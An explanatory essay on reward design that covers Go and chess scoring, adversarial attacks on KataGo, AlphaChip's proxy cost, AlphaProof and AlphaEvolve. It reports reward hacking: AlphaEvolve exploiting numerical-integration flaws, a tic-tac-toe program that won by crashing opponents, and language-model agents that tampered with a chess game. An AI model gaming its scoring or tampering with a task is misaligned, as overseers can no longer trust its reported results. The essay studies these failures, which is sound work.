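We can learn more about what people believe by watching them work. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues examined the habit of writing a reward, training a program on it, and revising the reward based on how the program behaves. The danger is that the designer stops when one program behaves well. That program may have failed to find a loophole that a better learner, or the same one after more training, would find. Daumé's reward for interpreting had such a loophole for six months, and his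 models never found it.

Trial and error doesn't look much like overconfidence, since the designer plans to revise the reward. Any overconfidence comes at the end, when the program behaves well and the designer takes this as proof that the reward is right.

### Would the rewards have been better without AlphaGo?

Researchers had reasons other than board games to give rewards little thought, and all of those reasons predate AlphaGo. Even a long list of careless rewards therefore wouldn't show that board games caused the carelessness.

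The benchmark culture that Roy describes can also make rewards seem easy to specify. A student who has only compared learning methods on Atari has used dozens of rewards and written none, and would be unprepared for a driving task whether or not anyone had mastered Go. Simulators can hide the difficulty too. A simulator records the position of every object, so a researcher can base a reward on the exact distance between a gripper and a door handle. She may discover how much she relied on that information only when she moves to a physical robot. The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem also treats the reward as given, along with the possible states and actions. Students learn to solve the problem as stated, even when they read elsewhere in their textbook that they should choose the reward with care.

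The form of a bad reward is a clue to where it came from. AlphaZero's designers rewarded only the result of the game. Someone who copied them too closely would reward a self-driving car only for arriving safely, and the car would probably never arrive. A reward that adds up points for speed, lane position and smooth steering is closer to the hand-written chess evaluations that AlphaZero made obsolete. If most faulty driving rewards are sums like this, their designers weren't copying AlphaZero. They may still have absorbed a vaguer idea from it, that the reward is the easy part, but this wouldn't necessarily show in the form of the reward.

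Comparing driving rewards from before and after AlphaGo would be more informative. Reviewers could apply the same checks to both groups without knowing the dates. Suppose they found serious faults in 40 percent of rewards from 2012 to 2015 and 60 percent of those from 2018 to 2021 (all numbers in this example are invented). The 20-point rise might only mean that researchers had moved on to harder driving tasks. So the reviewers would also check the formulas of control engineers, who write similar ones for the same vehicles but had less reason to follow AlphaGo. If the share of those formulas with serious faults rose from 35 to 50 percent, harder tasks could explain 15 of the 20 points, leaving about 5 for whatever was peculiar to reinforcement learning.

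Those 5 points still wouldn't belong to board games alone, because programs that learned Atari games became famous in the same period. To separate the two, researchers would need an experiment. They could assign students at random to study AlphaZero, an Atari program or something unrelated to games. Each student would then write a reward for a simulated cleaning robot and estimate the chance that the robot would behave acceptably. After training a robot on every reward, the researchers would calculate, for each group:

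overconfidence = average estimated chance of success - actual share of successes

| What the students studied (invented results) | Estimated chance | Actual share | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| An Atari program | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Something unrelated | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

These results would mean that studying games in general made the students more overconfident, and that most of the effect would have appeared without any board game. Even the students who never studied a game would have been too optimistic. If the Atari group had instead matched the unrelated group at 0.15, the extra overconfidence would be due to AlphaZero. An afternoon's reading is a much smaller influence than years of watching a field celebrate its Go programs, so a small difference between the groups wouldn't prove that the programs had little effect on people in the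 field at the time.

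## How exact the objectives of Go and chess programs were

The result of a chess game is almost perfectly clear. Determining who has won a game of Go is "a nontrivial task", according to the blog note *Terminating and Scoring Go* (2012). The note quotes a warning from OGS, an online Go server, that its scoring algorithm might make mistakes in certain tricky positions. Both sides of the argument have nevertheless assumed that the result of a board game is perfectly clear.

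### Two ways to count the same board

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, usually long before the board is full. Some of the stones left on the board are dead, meaning their owner couldn't save them if play continued. Human players agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count the score.

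Two copies of a beginner program can't reach that kind of agreement, and their games may stop before either side has closed its borders. AlphaGo Zero's designers therefore trained it with a simpler scoring rule from Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go*. A player gets one point for each of her stones on the board and one for each empty intersection that connects, directly or through other empty intersections, only to her stones. Every stone on the board counts, so nobody has to decide which stones are dead.

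The two methods can disagree about the winner. In this invented position on a 5-by-5 board, B is a black stone, W is a white stone and a dot is an empty point:

```
. . B W .
. . B W .
. W B W .
. . B W .
. . B W .
```

People would call the white stone on the left dead and take it off the board, because White has no room there to build a group that can survive. Black then scores 15, from 5 stones and 10 empty points, and White scores 10, from 5 stones and 5 empty points, so Black wins by 5.

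Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the stone stays on the board, so the nine empty points on the left connect to both colors and count for neither player. Black has 5 points. White has 6 stones and 5 empty points, for a total of 11, and wins by 6.

Black can avoid this by playing on instead of passing. Three more black stones capture the white one, and if White passes in the meantime, the Tromp-Taylor score also becomes 15 to 10. The extra moves don't lower Black's score, since a stone is worth as much as the empty point it fills. Under Japanese rules, which count surrounded territory instead of stones on the board, each of those moves would lose Black a point. *Comparison of some Go rules* lists this loss among the differences between the main rule sets.

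The Tromp-Taylor rule gives one score for any board position, but it matches human judgement only if the players have already captured the dead stones. Tromp and Taylor let people remove dead stones by agreement as "a practical shortcut", but put this in their comments rather than in the core rules that a computer needs.

AlphaGo Zero played its matches under Chinese rules, which differ slightly from the scoring rule it trained on. To save computing time, its designers also let it resign self-play games that it rated as clearly lost, so its own estimate decided those games instead of the scoring routine. To check these estimates, they had it play a tenth of the games to the end, and they made sure that fewer than 5 percent of resignations would have given up a win.

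Japanese scoring takes more work to turn into a program. KataGo, a free Go program that many players use to analyze their games, supports several rule sets. According to its rules page, the Japanese-style rules add two "cleanup" phases after the players pass. In the second, each move earns a point of compensation, so players no longer lose points by capturing dead stones. A few exotic positions still come out differently than they would under the official Japanese rules. According to the same page, the written Chinese rules appear to forbid repeating any earlier board position, a restriction called superko, but many Chinese tournaments don't apply it.

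These differences cause problems in an estimated one competition game in perhaps 10,000, according to Wikipedia's *Rules of Go*. But that estimate is for human players who aren't looking for such positions, and a program trained to win might find them far more often.

### Komi, draws and stalemate

Black moves first in Go, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi. Players have to agree on the amount, and it has changed over time. The American Go Association's *The Rules of Go* lists a memorandum on an increase that various Go organizations had adopted. If Black finishes seven points ahead on the board, Black wins by a point with a komi of 6, the usual figure in Britain, but loses by half a point with 7.5, the figure in AlphaGo Zero's matches. The reward for the same final position would therefore change from +1 to -1. The half point is also a choice, since it rules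 out ties.

The designers of a chess program have to decide what a draw is worth, and their choice affects how the program should play. AlphaZero's designers scored a loss as -1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1, which puts a draw halfway between the other two, as most tournaments do by giving each player half a point. Suppose a program can either take a certain draw or play a line that wins 45 percent of the time and loses otherwise. Under AlphaZero's scoring, the risky line averages 0.45 - 0.55 = -0.10, so the program should take the draw. If chess used the scoring of football leagues, with three points for a win and one for a draw, the risky line would average 1.35 points and the program should choose it.

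The rules of chess have changed which positions count as draws. Stalemate, in which a player has no legal move but is not in check, was a win for the opponent in shatranj, an early form of chess, and is a draw today. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch under nine altered versions of the rules, one of which made stalemate a win again. AlphaZero learned all nine games with the same settings, so each set of rules gave it a usable reward.

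Even in a game with 64 squares and a few dozen rules, changing one rule sometimes meant changing another to close a loophole. Under the usual rules, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. In one of the variants Tomašev and colleagues designed, pawns could move backwards, so a player could have put off the draw forever by moving a pawn back and forth. They changed the draw rule in that variant so that pawn moves no longer reset the count.

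### A win that people would have given to the other side

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo. Each program played thousands of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internals. During a game it could place stones or pass, like any other player.

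Their first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, which is roughly as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker claimed one corner of the board and scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, then the attacker passed, and the game ended. As in the 5-by-5 example, the scattered stones prevented KataGo's territory from counting. Most people would have called those stones dead and given KataGo the game. Human amateurs beat the same attacker.

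KataGo could have played on and captured the dead stones, so passing was a mistake under its own rules. Wang and colleagues rejected the explanation that it passed because it played by human conventions. They had switched off its optional features for human-style play and set it to use a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which was also the most common rule set in its training. That version did clear dead stones, but only from areas that KataGo could hold while passing on every turn. Few areas are that secure, and Black's side of the small board isn't, because Black hasn't yet divided it into separate enclosed spaces.

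The attacker's wins are harder to classify. If the goal is to play Go as people understand it, they are specification gaming, because the attacker received full reward for games that people would say it had lost. But Wang and colleagues wanted to find weaknesses in KataGo under the rules it was set to use, and for that purpose the wins were genuine. The scoring routine applied its rule exactly and returned +1 either way, but whether the rule was the right one depended on the researchers' purpose.

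Wang and colleagues stopped this attack with a simple patch that kept KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside already secure territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

### A win under any scoring rule

The researchers next trained a new attacker against the patched program. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, which swung the score enough to decide the game under any counting method. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and it often did not lower that estimate until one move before the capture.

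KataGo lost less often when it searched more positions per move, but it still lost most games. The attacker won 97.3 percent of games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which already made it much stronger than any human. At 10 million positions per move, a search that takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker won 72 percent of 50 games. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and beat it even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

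KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions containing such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it regained much of its success after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One trained KataGo over nine rounds, in each of which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then learned to resist it. The other used a vision transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of neural network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring. The table shows results with each defended program searching 65,536 positions per move, a very large amount.

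| Defence | Win rate of a later attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo's network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

All three attackers in the table used rings. Tseng and colleagues also found a different trick that beat a KataGo network from December 2023 in 91 percent of games, at a lower search setting of 512 positions. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then needed to recapture one, but the superko rule forbade the recapture. KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained with superko and its network received a list of the moves that the rule made illegal.

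The ring attack raises a different issue from the passing attack. The reward was right, because KataGo loses the game when it loses the ring, and the scoring routine would have recorded -1 each time. But self-play had produced too few of these games for KataGo to learn from. Leike and colleagues would call this a robustness problem, since the stated reward and the real aim agree. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots does little to make a program explore.

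One can still argue that the designers specified the task badly. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, count the choice of training environment as part of specifying a task. If KataGo's developers wanted a program that could beat anybody, they trained it for a narrower task by having it play only against itself. That seems a fair criticism of the training, but a better-written reward wouldn't have fixed the problem. Anyone who concluded from AlphaZero that an exact reward and enough self-play produce reliable skill would have been wrong even about Go.

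### Small leads

AlphaGo often kept only a narrow lead late in a game, which surprised commentators. Human players tend to treat a large lead as a sign of strength and as insurance against later mistakes. AlphaGo's reward did not depend on the margin of victory, so extra points helped only where they made the win safer.

Suppose a program must choose between two moves. In this invented example, the safe move wins by 1.5 points 98 percent of the time and otherwise loses by 1.5. The ambitious move wins by 20.5 points 85 percent of the time and otherwise loses by 10.5. The table gives each move's average reward under four rules.

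| Reward | Safe move | Ambitious move |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for a win, -1 for a loss | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Margin in points | 1.44 | 15.85 |
| Win or loss, plus 0.01 × margin | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Win or loss, plus 0.03 × margin | 1.00 | 1.18 |

A program rewarded only for winning plays the safe move, while one rewarded for its margin of victory takes risks. If the reward combines both, the choice depends on the weight given to each point. The program starts to lose games it could have won when that weight exceeds about 0.018.

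*Leela Zero Score* describes a Go program trained on a 9-by-9 board to predict the difference in score instead of the chance of winning. The program played sensibly, but in its games against a strong amateur, its designers found that it was prone to mistakes when the result was close, which is when a single point matters most.

KataGo's designers kept the reward for winning and added a smaller term for points. This makes sense for a program that people use to study their games, because they want to know which moves waste points. Once a win is nearly certain, a reward for winning alone barely distinguishes a careful move from one that wastes five points.

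DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win, so its narrow wins did not reveal a fault in its reward, even though commentators expected it to win the way a confident human would. The same reward would have been wrong for a teaching program. A designer who wants both wins and points has to choose how much a point is worth relative to a win, because the rules of Go don't determine this.

### When a player can do more than move

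AlphaZero could affect the world only by choosing a legal move, so it couldn't edit the board, change the score or interfere with its opponent's computer. Krakovna and colleagues observe that designers commonly assume an agent can't alter its own task specification, which is true in a sealed-off simulator but not in the real world, where the reward is stored on a physical computer or in somebody's head.

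A simulator can also contain mistakes that an agent can exploit through ordinary actions. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. It could do this because its designer had made a wrong assumption about the simulated physics. A board game has no physics to get wrong, and its rules are short enough to check thoroughly, but the software that runs it can still fail. A 2018 collection of such stories by Joel Lehman and colleagues includes a tic-tac-toe program that won by crashing its opponents. Its designers had presumably thought of a move only as a mark on the board, but it was also data that another program had to process.

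In 2025 researchers found that some language-model agents told to win at chess tampered with the game instead of playing it. AlphaZero had the same goal, and the rules of chess were equally exact in both cases. But AlphaZero could only choose moves, so its designers never had to write a rule against tampering.

These rewards were exact, but that depended on people choosing the rules, including the komi and the treatment of dead stones, and on the program being able to do nothing except make moves. An engineer who wants to reward a program for a working circuit or a correct proof has to decide what counts as success and make sure the program can't access whatever checks the result.

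## Rewards written for engineering and mathematics

After the board games, researchers at DeepMind and Google applied similar methods to compressing video, laying out computer chips and proving theorems. In each case, someone had to decide what to score and then build a way to calculate the score.

### Video compression as a contest with the past

A video encoder chooses a whole number from 0 to 255 for each frame. A low number keeps more detail but uses more data. The user sets a target bitrate, the amount of data per second of video, and the encoder should produce the best picture it can within that limit. If it uses too much data on a quiet conversation at the start, it will have too little left for a car chase later.

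Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, gave this job to MuZero. The team, from DeepMind and Google, measured picture quality by comparing each pixel of the compressed video with the original:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher number means a smaller error. It is a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense, because the computer measures it after the encoder has run.

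The program also needed to stay within the budget. A common solution is to subtract a weighted penalty from the reward for going over, but no single weight suited every video and target. The researchers tried adjusting the weight during training, but this method was hard to tune and gave poor results.

They turned the task into a contest instead. For each combination of video and target, the training system keeps a running average of the program's past PSNR and another of its past overshoot, which is the bitrate minus the target. It then scores each new attempt against this record:

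- If the record and the new attempt are both within budget, the program gets +1 for a higher PSNR than its record and -1 for a lower one.
- If either is over budget, PSNR doesn't count. The program gets +1 for a smaller excess than its record and -1 for a larger one.

A tie earns 0. The table shows three attempts at a target of 512 kilobits per second (kbps), with invented numbers.

| Past record | New attempt | Reward | Reason |
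|---|---|---|---|
| 36.0 dB at 508 kbps | 36.4 dB at 510 kbps | +1 | Both are within budget and the picture is better |
| 36.0 dB at 508 kbps | 37.5 dB at 520 kbps | -1 | The new attempt is over budget |
| 36.0 dB at 522 kbps | 35.2 dB at 518 kbps | +1 | Both are over budget, but the new attempt is over by less |

The record then moves toward the latest result. If each new attempt counts for a tenth of the average, the first attempt raises the record from 36.0 to 36.04 dB, and the program has to do slightly better next time. As in self-play, the standard rises as the program improves, but here the program is compared with its own past results instead of playing an opponent.

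This reward looks a lot like AlphaZero's. Beating the record by 0.01 dB earns as much as beating it by 1 dB, and the designers didn't have to decide how many kilobits a decibel is worth. In a second version they did, because they wanted the program to save data when it couldn't improve the picture. They replaced PSNR in the contest with PSNR - 0.005 × overshoot, which made using 20 kbps less count as much as gaining 0.1 dB. They chose 0.005 because it was roughly the average trade-off between quality and bitrate in their training videos, and small changes to it made little difference.

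Mandhane and colleagues trained the program on 20,000 short videos and tested it on 3,062 five-second clips from YouTube. They compared it with the standard controller in libvpx, a widely used open-source encoder. For the same PSNR, the first version needed 4.72 percent less data on average than the standard controller, and the second needed 6.28 percent less. The standard controller went over budget in 64 percent of tests, the first version in 20 percent and the second in 16 percent.

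But PSNR ignores how viewers perceive a video, so it treats an error in an actor's face like an equally large error in the grass behind him. The team therefore also measured the results with VMAF, a score designed to reflect perceived quality. On VMAF, the second version saved only 1.88 percent, less than a third of its saving on PSNR, and the first saved 0.53 percent.

The program still did better than the standard controller, so PSNR was a usable proxy, but most of the improvement was specific to PSNR. The researchers could see this because they also measured VMAF, which they hadn't rewarded. They suggest that VMAF could replace PSNR as the reward. That might well give viewers a better picture, but the team would then need another independent check, such as a panel of viewers.

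### AlphaChip's stand-in for a finished chip

A chip contains large blocks called macros, many of them memory, along with up to millions of much smaller standard cells. Engineers have to place the macros before they know exactly where the wires will run. A bad placement can make the chip slower or make it use more power.

In June 2021 a Google team reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement-learning program could produce layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human engineers on all key measures. Google later named the program AlphaChip. It places macros one at a time on a grid, a simpler method then places groups of standard cells around them, and the program receives the negative of this cost as its reward:

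proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space. The weights are a matter of choice. Google's published code set the density weight to 1.0 by default, but Google's engineers advised outside researchers to use 0.5.

Google's designers used a proxy because measuring a chip's power use and timing takes too long. Commercial design software can report both after routing every wire, but that can take hours. The current version of AlphaChip's code tries 256 layouts in each round of training, and the suggested number of rounds is 200, for a total of 51,200 layouts. If routing took an hour per layout (an invented figure), checking them one after another would take almost six years.

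The shortcuts inside the proxy seem to do little damage. It groups cells, uses a coarse grid and only roughly models where wires attach, but *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that these approximations saved a lot of time without much loss in the quality of the feedback. However, the proxy has no term for power, or for timing, which depends on whether signals arrive before the chip's clock ticks.

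*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised through 2025) examines how much this matters. It compares the proxy cost of layouts from several methods with the final measurements from commercial software. The table gives the results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in an older 45-nanometer technology. Total lateness adds up how far signals miss their deadlines. Smaller is better in every column.

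| Layout method | Proxy cost | Wire after routing (meters) | Power (milliwatts) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 |
| Commercial placement tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 |
| RePlAce, an academic tool | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 |

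Simulated annealing, a decades-old method, makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps those that lower the cost. Here it had the best proxy cost but the worst timing, while the human layout had the worst proxy cost and the best timing.

This is partly because wire length contributed only 0.054 to the human layout's proxy cost of 1.263, and density and congestion contributed the rest. AlphaChip's layout scored slightly worse on wire length, at 0.066, but about 0.3 better on the other two terms. After routing, it had 28 percent more wire than the human layout. The human layout was more congested, but the software still routed it without breaking any manufacturing rules.

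BlackParrot at 45 nanometers is an extreme case. In a 7-nanometer version of the same processor, simulated annealing beat AlphaChip on both proxy cost and timing, so the proxy ranked those two correctly. Cheng and colleagues also ran a more systematic test, using 30 AlphaChip layouts of a smaller processor called Ariane, all with a proxy cost below 1.0. They calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which considers every pair of layouts and asks whether two measures rank them in the same order:

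correlation = (pairs in the same order - pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The correlation equals 1 if the two measures put every pair of layouts in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and -1 if they never agree. Thirty layouts make 435 pairs. The correlation between proxy cost and final wire length was 0.40, which corresponds to about 305 pairs in the same order and 130 in the opposite order. For power it was 0.32. For chip area and the two measures of timing it was between 0.05 and 0.09, which is close to chance.

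This was a demanding test of the proxy because the layouts were all fairly good, and a proxy may separate good layouts from terrible ones without ranking the good ones correctly. Timing also varies a lot by chance. In nine training runs on Ariane, total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds while the proxy cost stayed between 0.934 and 0.965. Still, a program spends the later part of its training choosing among fairly good layouts, and there the proxy gave almost no guidance about timing.

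### Google's reply and what it leaves open

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defended AlphaChip against what they called unfounded skepticism. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini had helped create AlphaChip, and Jeff Dean is Google's chief scientist. They were responding to an earlier version of the San Diego study. Cheng and colleagues list the paper's main objections: the study had not been peer reviewed, had not pre-trained AlphaChip on other chips, might have stopped training too early, and had used old chip technologies and too little computing power.

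Some of these objections were reasonable, since a program meant to learn from earlier chips is at a disadvantage if it starts from scratch. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the pre-trained version that Google released in August 2024, twice the suggested number of training rounds, and two sets of 7-nanometer tests. They used less hardware than Google had but let training run longer. On Google's public test chip, they reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 Google had published, so they probably trained the program properly. An engineering journal accepted the new study after peer review.

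In the new comparison, simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of nine cases, but AlphaChip had better timing than simulated annealing in six of nine. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of six cases involving larger designs. AlphaChip also used far more computing time than simulated annealing for BlackParrot at 45 nanometers, the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours compared with 896.

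Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the program. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* quotes Dean as saying that AlphaChip's "superhuman chip layouts are used in hardware around the world". Google can measure its finished chips, but it has not released all the data and code that outsiders would need to repeat the original work. Production use is good evidence that the layouts are acceptable, but it doesn't show that they are better than other methods would have produced. It also doesn't show that the proxy is responsible for their quality, since engineers can run the slow software on several layouts and discard the bad ones.

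The dispute over whether AlphaChip beats older methods is partly separate from the question of its reward. Simulated annealing used the same proxy, so replacing reinforcement learning with annealing wouldn't add the missing timing term. None of the five objections listed above rebuts the finding that the proxy tracks timing poorly. Later work on the same problem accepts that the proxy is imperfect. *DiversePlace* (2026) trains a program to find several different layouts with short estimated wiring, so that engineers can choose among them once they have better measurements.

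### A proof checker as referee

Mathematics comes closer to Go. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so a wrong argument gets no credit, however elegant it is.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a language model with the AlphaZero algorithm. AlphaProof searches for steps that complete a proof, much as AlphaZero searched for moves that win a game, and Lean checks whether it has succeeded. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold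 medal. The work took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), whereas the students get nine hours.

Go needs only one set of rules, but AlphaProof needed millions of statements to practise on, and most mathematics is written in ordinary language. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the full account of the method in *Nature*, describes how the team trained a language model to translate problems into Lean. The model turned about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements. DAIR.AI's summary of the paper gives the model's success rate as 60 percent for a single attempt.

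Lean can't check whether a problem has been translated into it correctly. Suppose the problem is to find every whole number n, starting from 0, for which n - 5 is negative. The answer is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A careless translator might declare n to be one of Lean's natural numbers, for which subtraction stops at zero, so that 2 - 5 equals 0. Then n - 5 is never negative, and a program could prove that no such n exists. Lean would correctly accept the proof, even though the answer is wrong for the original problem.

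A translation can also contain conditions that contradict each other, such as x > 3 and x < 3. Any conclusion then follows, and the proof is trivial. A program that could choose among translations would get its reward more easily by choosing contradictory ones.

AlphaProof can still learn from a mistranslated problem, because proving or disproving the altered statement is also practice. The 40 percent failure rate would matter much more at the Olympiad, where a proof of the wrong statement would earn no credit, so people translated those problems by hand.

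People therefore don't have to check the proofs when a proof checker does it, but they still have to check the statements being proved. This saves a lot of work when a one-line statement has a proof hundreds of lines long. It helps less in a new area of research, where a statement may depend on dozens of definitions, any of which could be subtly wrong.

### AlphaEvolve and 67 scoring programs

In many mathematical problems, the goal is to find an object instead of a proof. One example is the kissing number problem, which is to find the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. On a flat table, six equal coins fit around a seventh. Nobody knows the answer in 11 dimensions, but anyone who finds a larger arrangement than the current best raises the known minimum.

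*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) reports results on 67 problems, most of this general kind, using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs that search for good objects. A language model rewrites the more successful programs, a scoring program written by the user tests the new versions, and the best become the basis for the next round. The user faces the same problem as in reinforcement learning, that of writing a score that rewards what she wants, though this isn't reinforcement learning because the scores don't retrain the language model.

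In most cases AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution, and in several it found a better one. It raised the lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. In a problem about how evenly a function can overlap with a shifted copy of itself, it lowered the best upper bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032. The paper also reports some problems where it fell short of the best known result.

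Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. For the kissing number, the scoring program penalized each pair of outer balls by the amount they overlapped, so a total penalty of zero meant a valid arrangement. Because computers round numbers, the search often couldn't reach exactly zero. The researchers accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰ and then showed mathematically that an exact arrangement existed close by.

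Scoring each arrangement as valid or invalid would have given the search little guidance. Irpan saw the same drawback in rewarding only a finished result. For a different problem, about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on distances worked better than a count of how many touched. Partial credit was safe in both problems because only a perfect solution could get a perfect score.

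### How AlphaEvolve exploited the scores

Georgiev and colleagues report what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. The clearest case was the first problem they tried. They asked for a function f that makes a certain ratio as large as possible:

score = smallest value, for t from 0 to 1, of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

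Roughly, the function should overlap well with every shifted copy of itself, relative to its total size. The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. Numerical integration uses a function's height at a limited number of points, so the estimate can be wrong if the function changes wildly between them. AlphaEvolve always found such a function eventually and received an impossibly high score.

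The mathematicians could tell that the score was an error because earlier work had proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. On a problem with no proven limit, the same flaw might have looked like a discovery until somebody recalculated the integrals. The researchers say that if they tried this problem again, they would allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, which had worked well on similar problems and would prevent AlphaEvolve from adding a spike that the scoring missed.

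Other exploits came from replacing a condition on infinitely many points with a check on a few. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the scoring program tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x - 0.5)(x - 0.6) passes. It is zero at 0.5 and 0.6 and positive at the other test points, but at 0.55 it equals -0.0025. Testing every 0.01 would catch this function and miss one with a narrower dip. (The example is invented, but the paper describes this type of flaw.)

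Exact arithmetic can stop a search from exploiting rounding errors. For one problem, the team compared a fast scoring program that used rounded decimals with a slower one that used exact fractions. The fast program could give high scores to invalid solutions, but the slower one allowed fewer attempts in the same time. A user can search with the fast program and check the top-scoring solutions with the exact one, as long as the fast program isn't so easy to exploit that all of those solutions are invalid.

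Even a flawless score may measure only part of what a mathematician wants. In one set of experiments, researchers used AlphaEvolve to look for a method of constructing small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points containing a line in every direction. They wanted the method to work for infinitely many prime numbers, but a program can test only finitely many, so the score was an average over a selection of large primes. A high score suggested a general pattern but did not prove it.

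In three dimensions, another Google system, Deep Think, wrote a proof that the pattern held, and AlphaProof turned it into a proof that Lean could check. In four dimensions, the argument involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. Even the three-dimensional proof was possible only because volunteers had already added all the necessary steps to Lean's library.

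### The human work behind each referee

AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve are the best evidence that people can write a good reward for a task outside games. Both produced results that mathematicians could verify independently of the score. The two rewards took very different amounts of work, and the few hours spent preparing an AlphaEvolve problem understate the human effort involved. Georgiev and colleagues found that the system always did much better when an expert in the particular problem was using it, and experts were needed to recognize which high scores were false. AlphaProof's team didn't have to write Lean only because other people had spent years building the checker and its library.

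| Case | What the score settled exactly | What people still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero for video | Pixel error and file size | Choose a measure of quality and test it against others |
| AlphaChip | The proxy cost of a layout | Route the wires with slow software and compare the results |
| AlphaProof | Whether a proof follows from a formal statement | Build the library and check important translations |
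| AlphaEvolve | Whatever the user's program calculated | Write a new score for each problem, find its flaws and prove general claims |

Video compression gives more limited support. The budget was easy to enforce, and engineers already had several measures of picture quality. But the program's advantage shrank by more than two-thirds when the team changed the measure.

AlphaChip is the weakest case because commercial software, which measures a chip's timing and power quite well, is too slow to evaluate every layout a program tries in training. An accurate measure is therefore not enough if the program needs tens of thousands of evaluations. A designer can train on a fast proxy and use the slower software only for the best candidates, but this takes extra computing time and requires someone to notice when the two disagree.

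## Rewards for training language models

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning need a reward for each kind of task. A computer can compare the answer to a math problem with a known one and run tests on a repaired program, but it has no such check for a letter of condolence. For tasks like the letter, developers train reward models or, increasingly, have another language model grade the response against a written list of criteria.

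### Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward model, as used in RLHF, gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores so that this formula predicts which of two answers a judge prefers:

probability that the judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B - score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is 73 percent. If the judge preferred B, training raises B's score relative to A's.

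The score is a proxy for the real aim, and training to raise it eventually makes the results worse. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues trained against one reward model and measured the results with a second, "gold" model that stood in for the real aim. Beyond a certain point, further training lowered the gold score.

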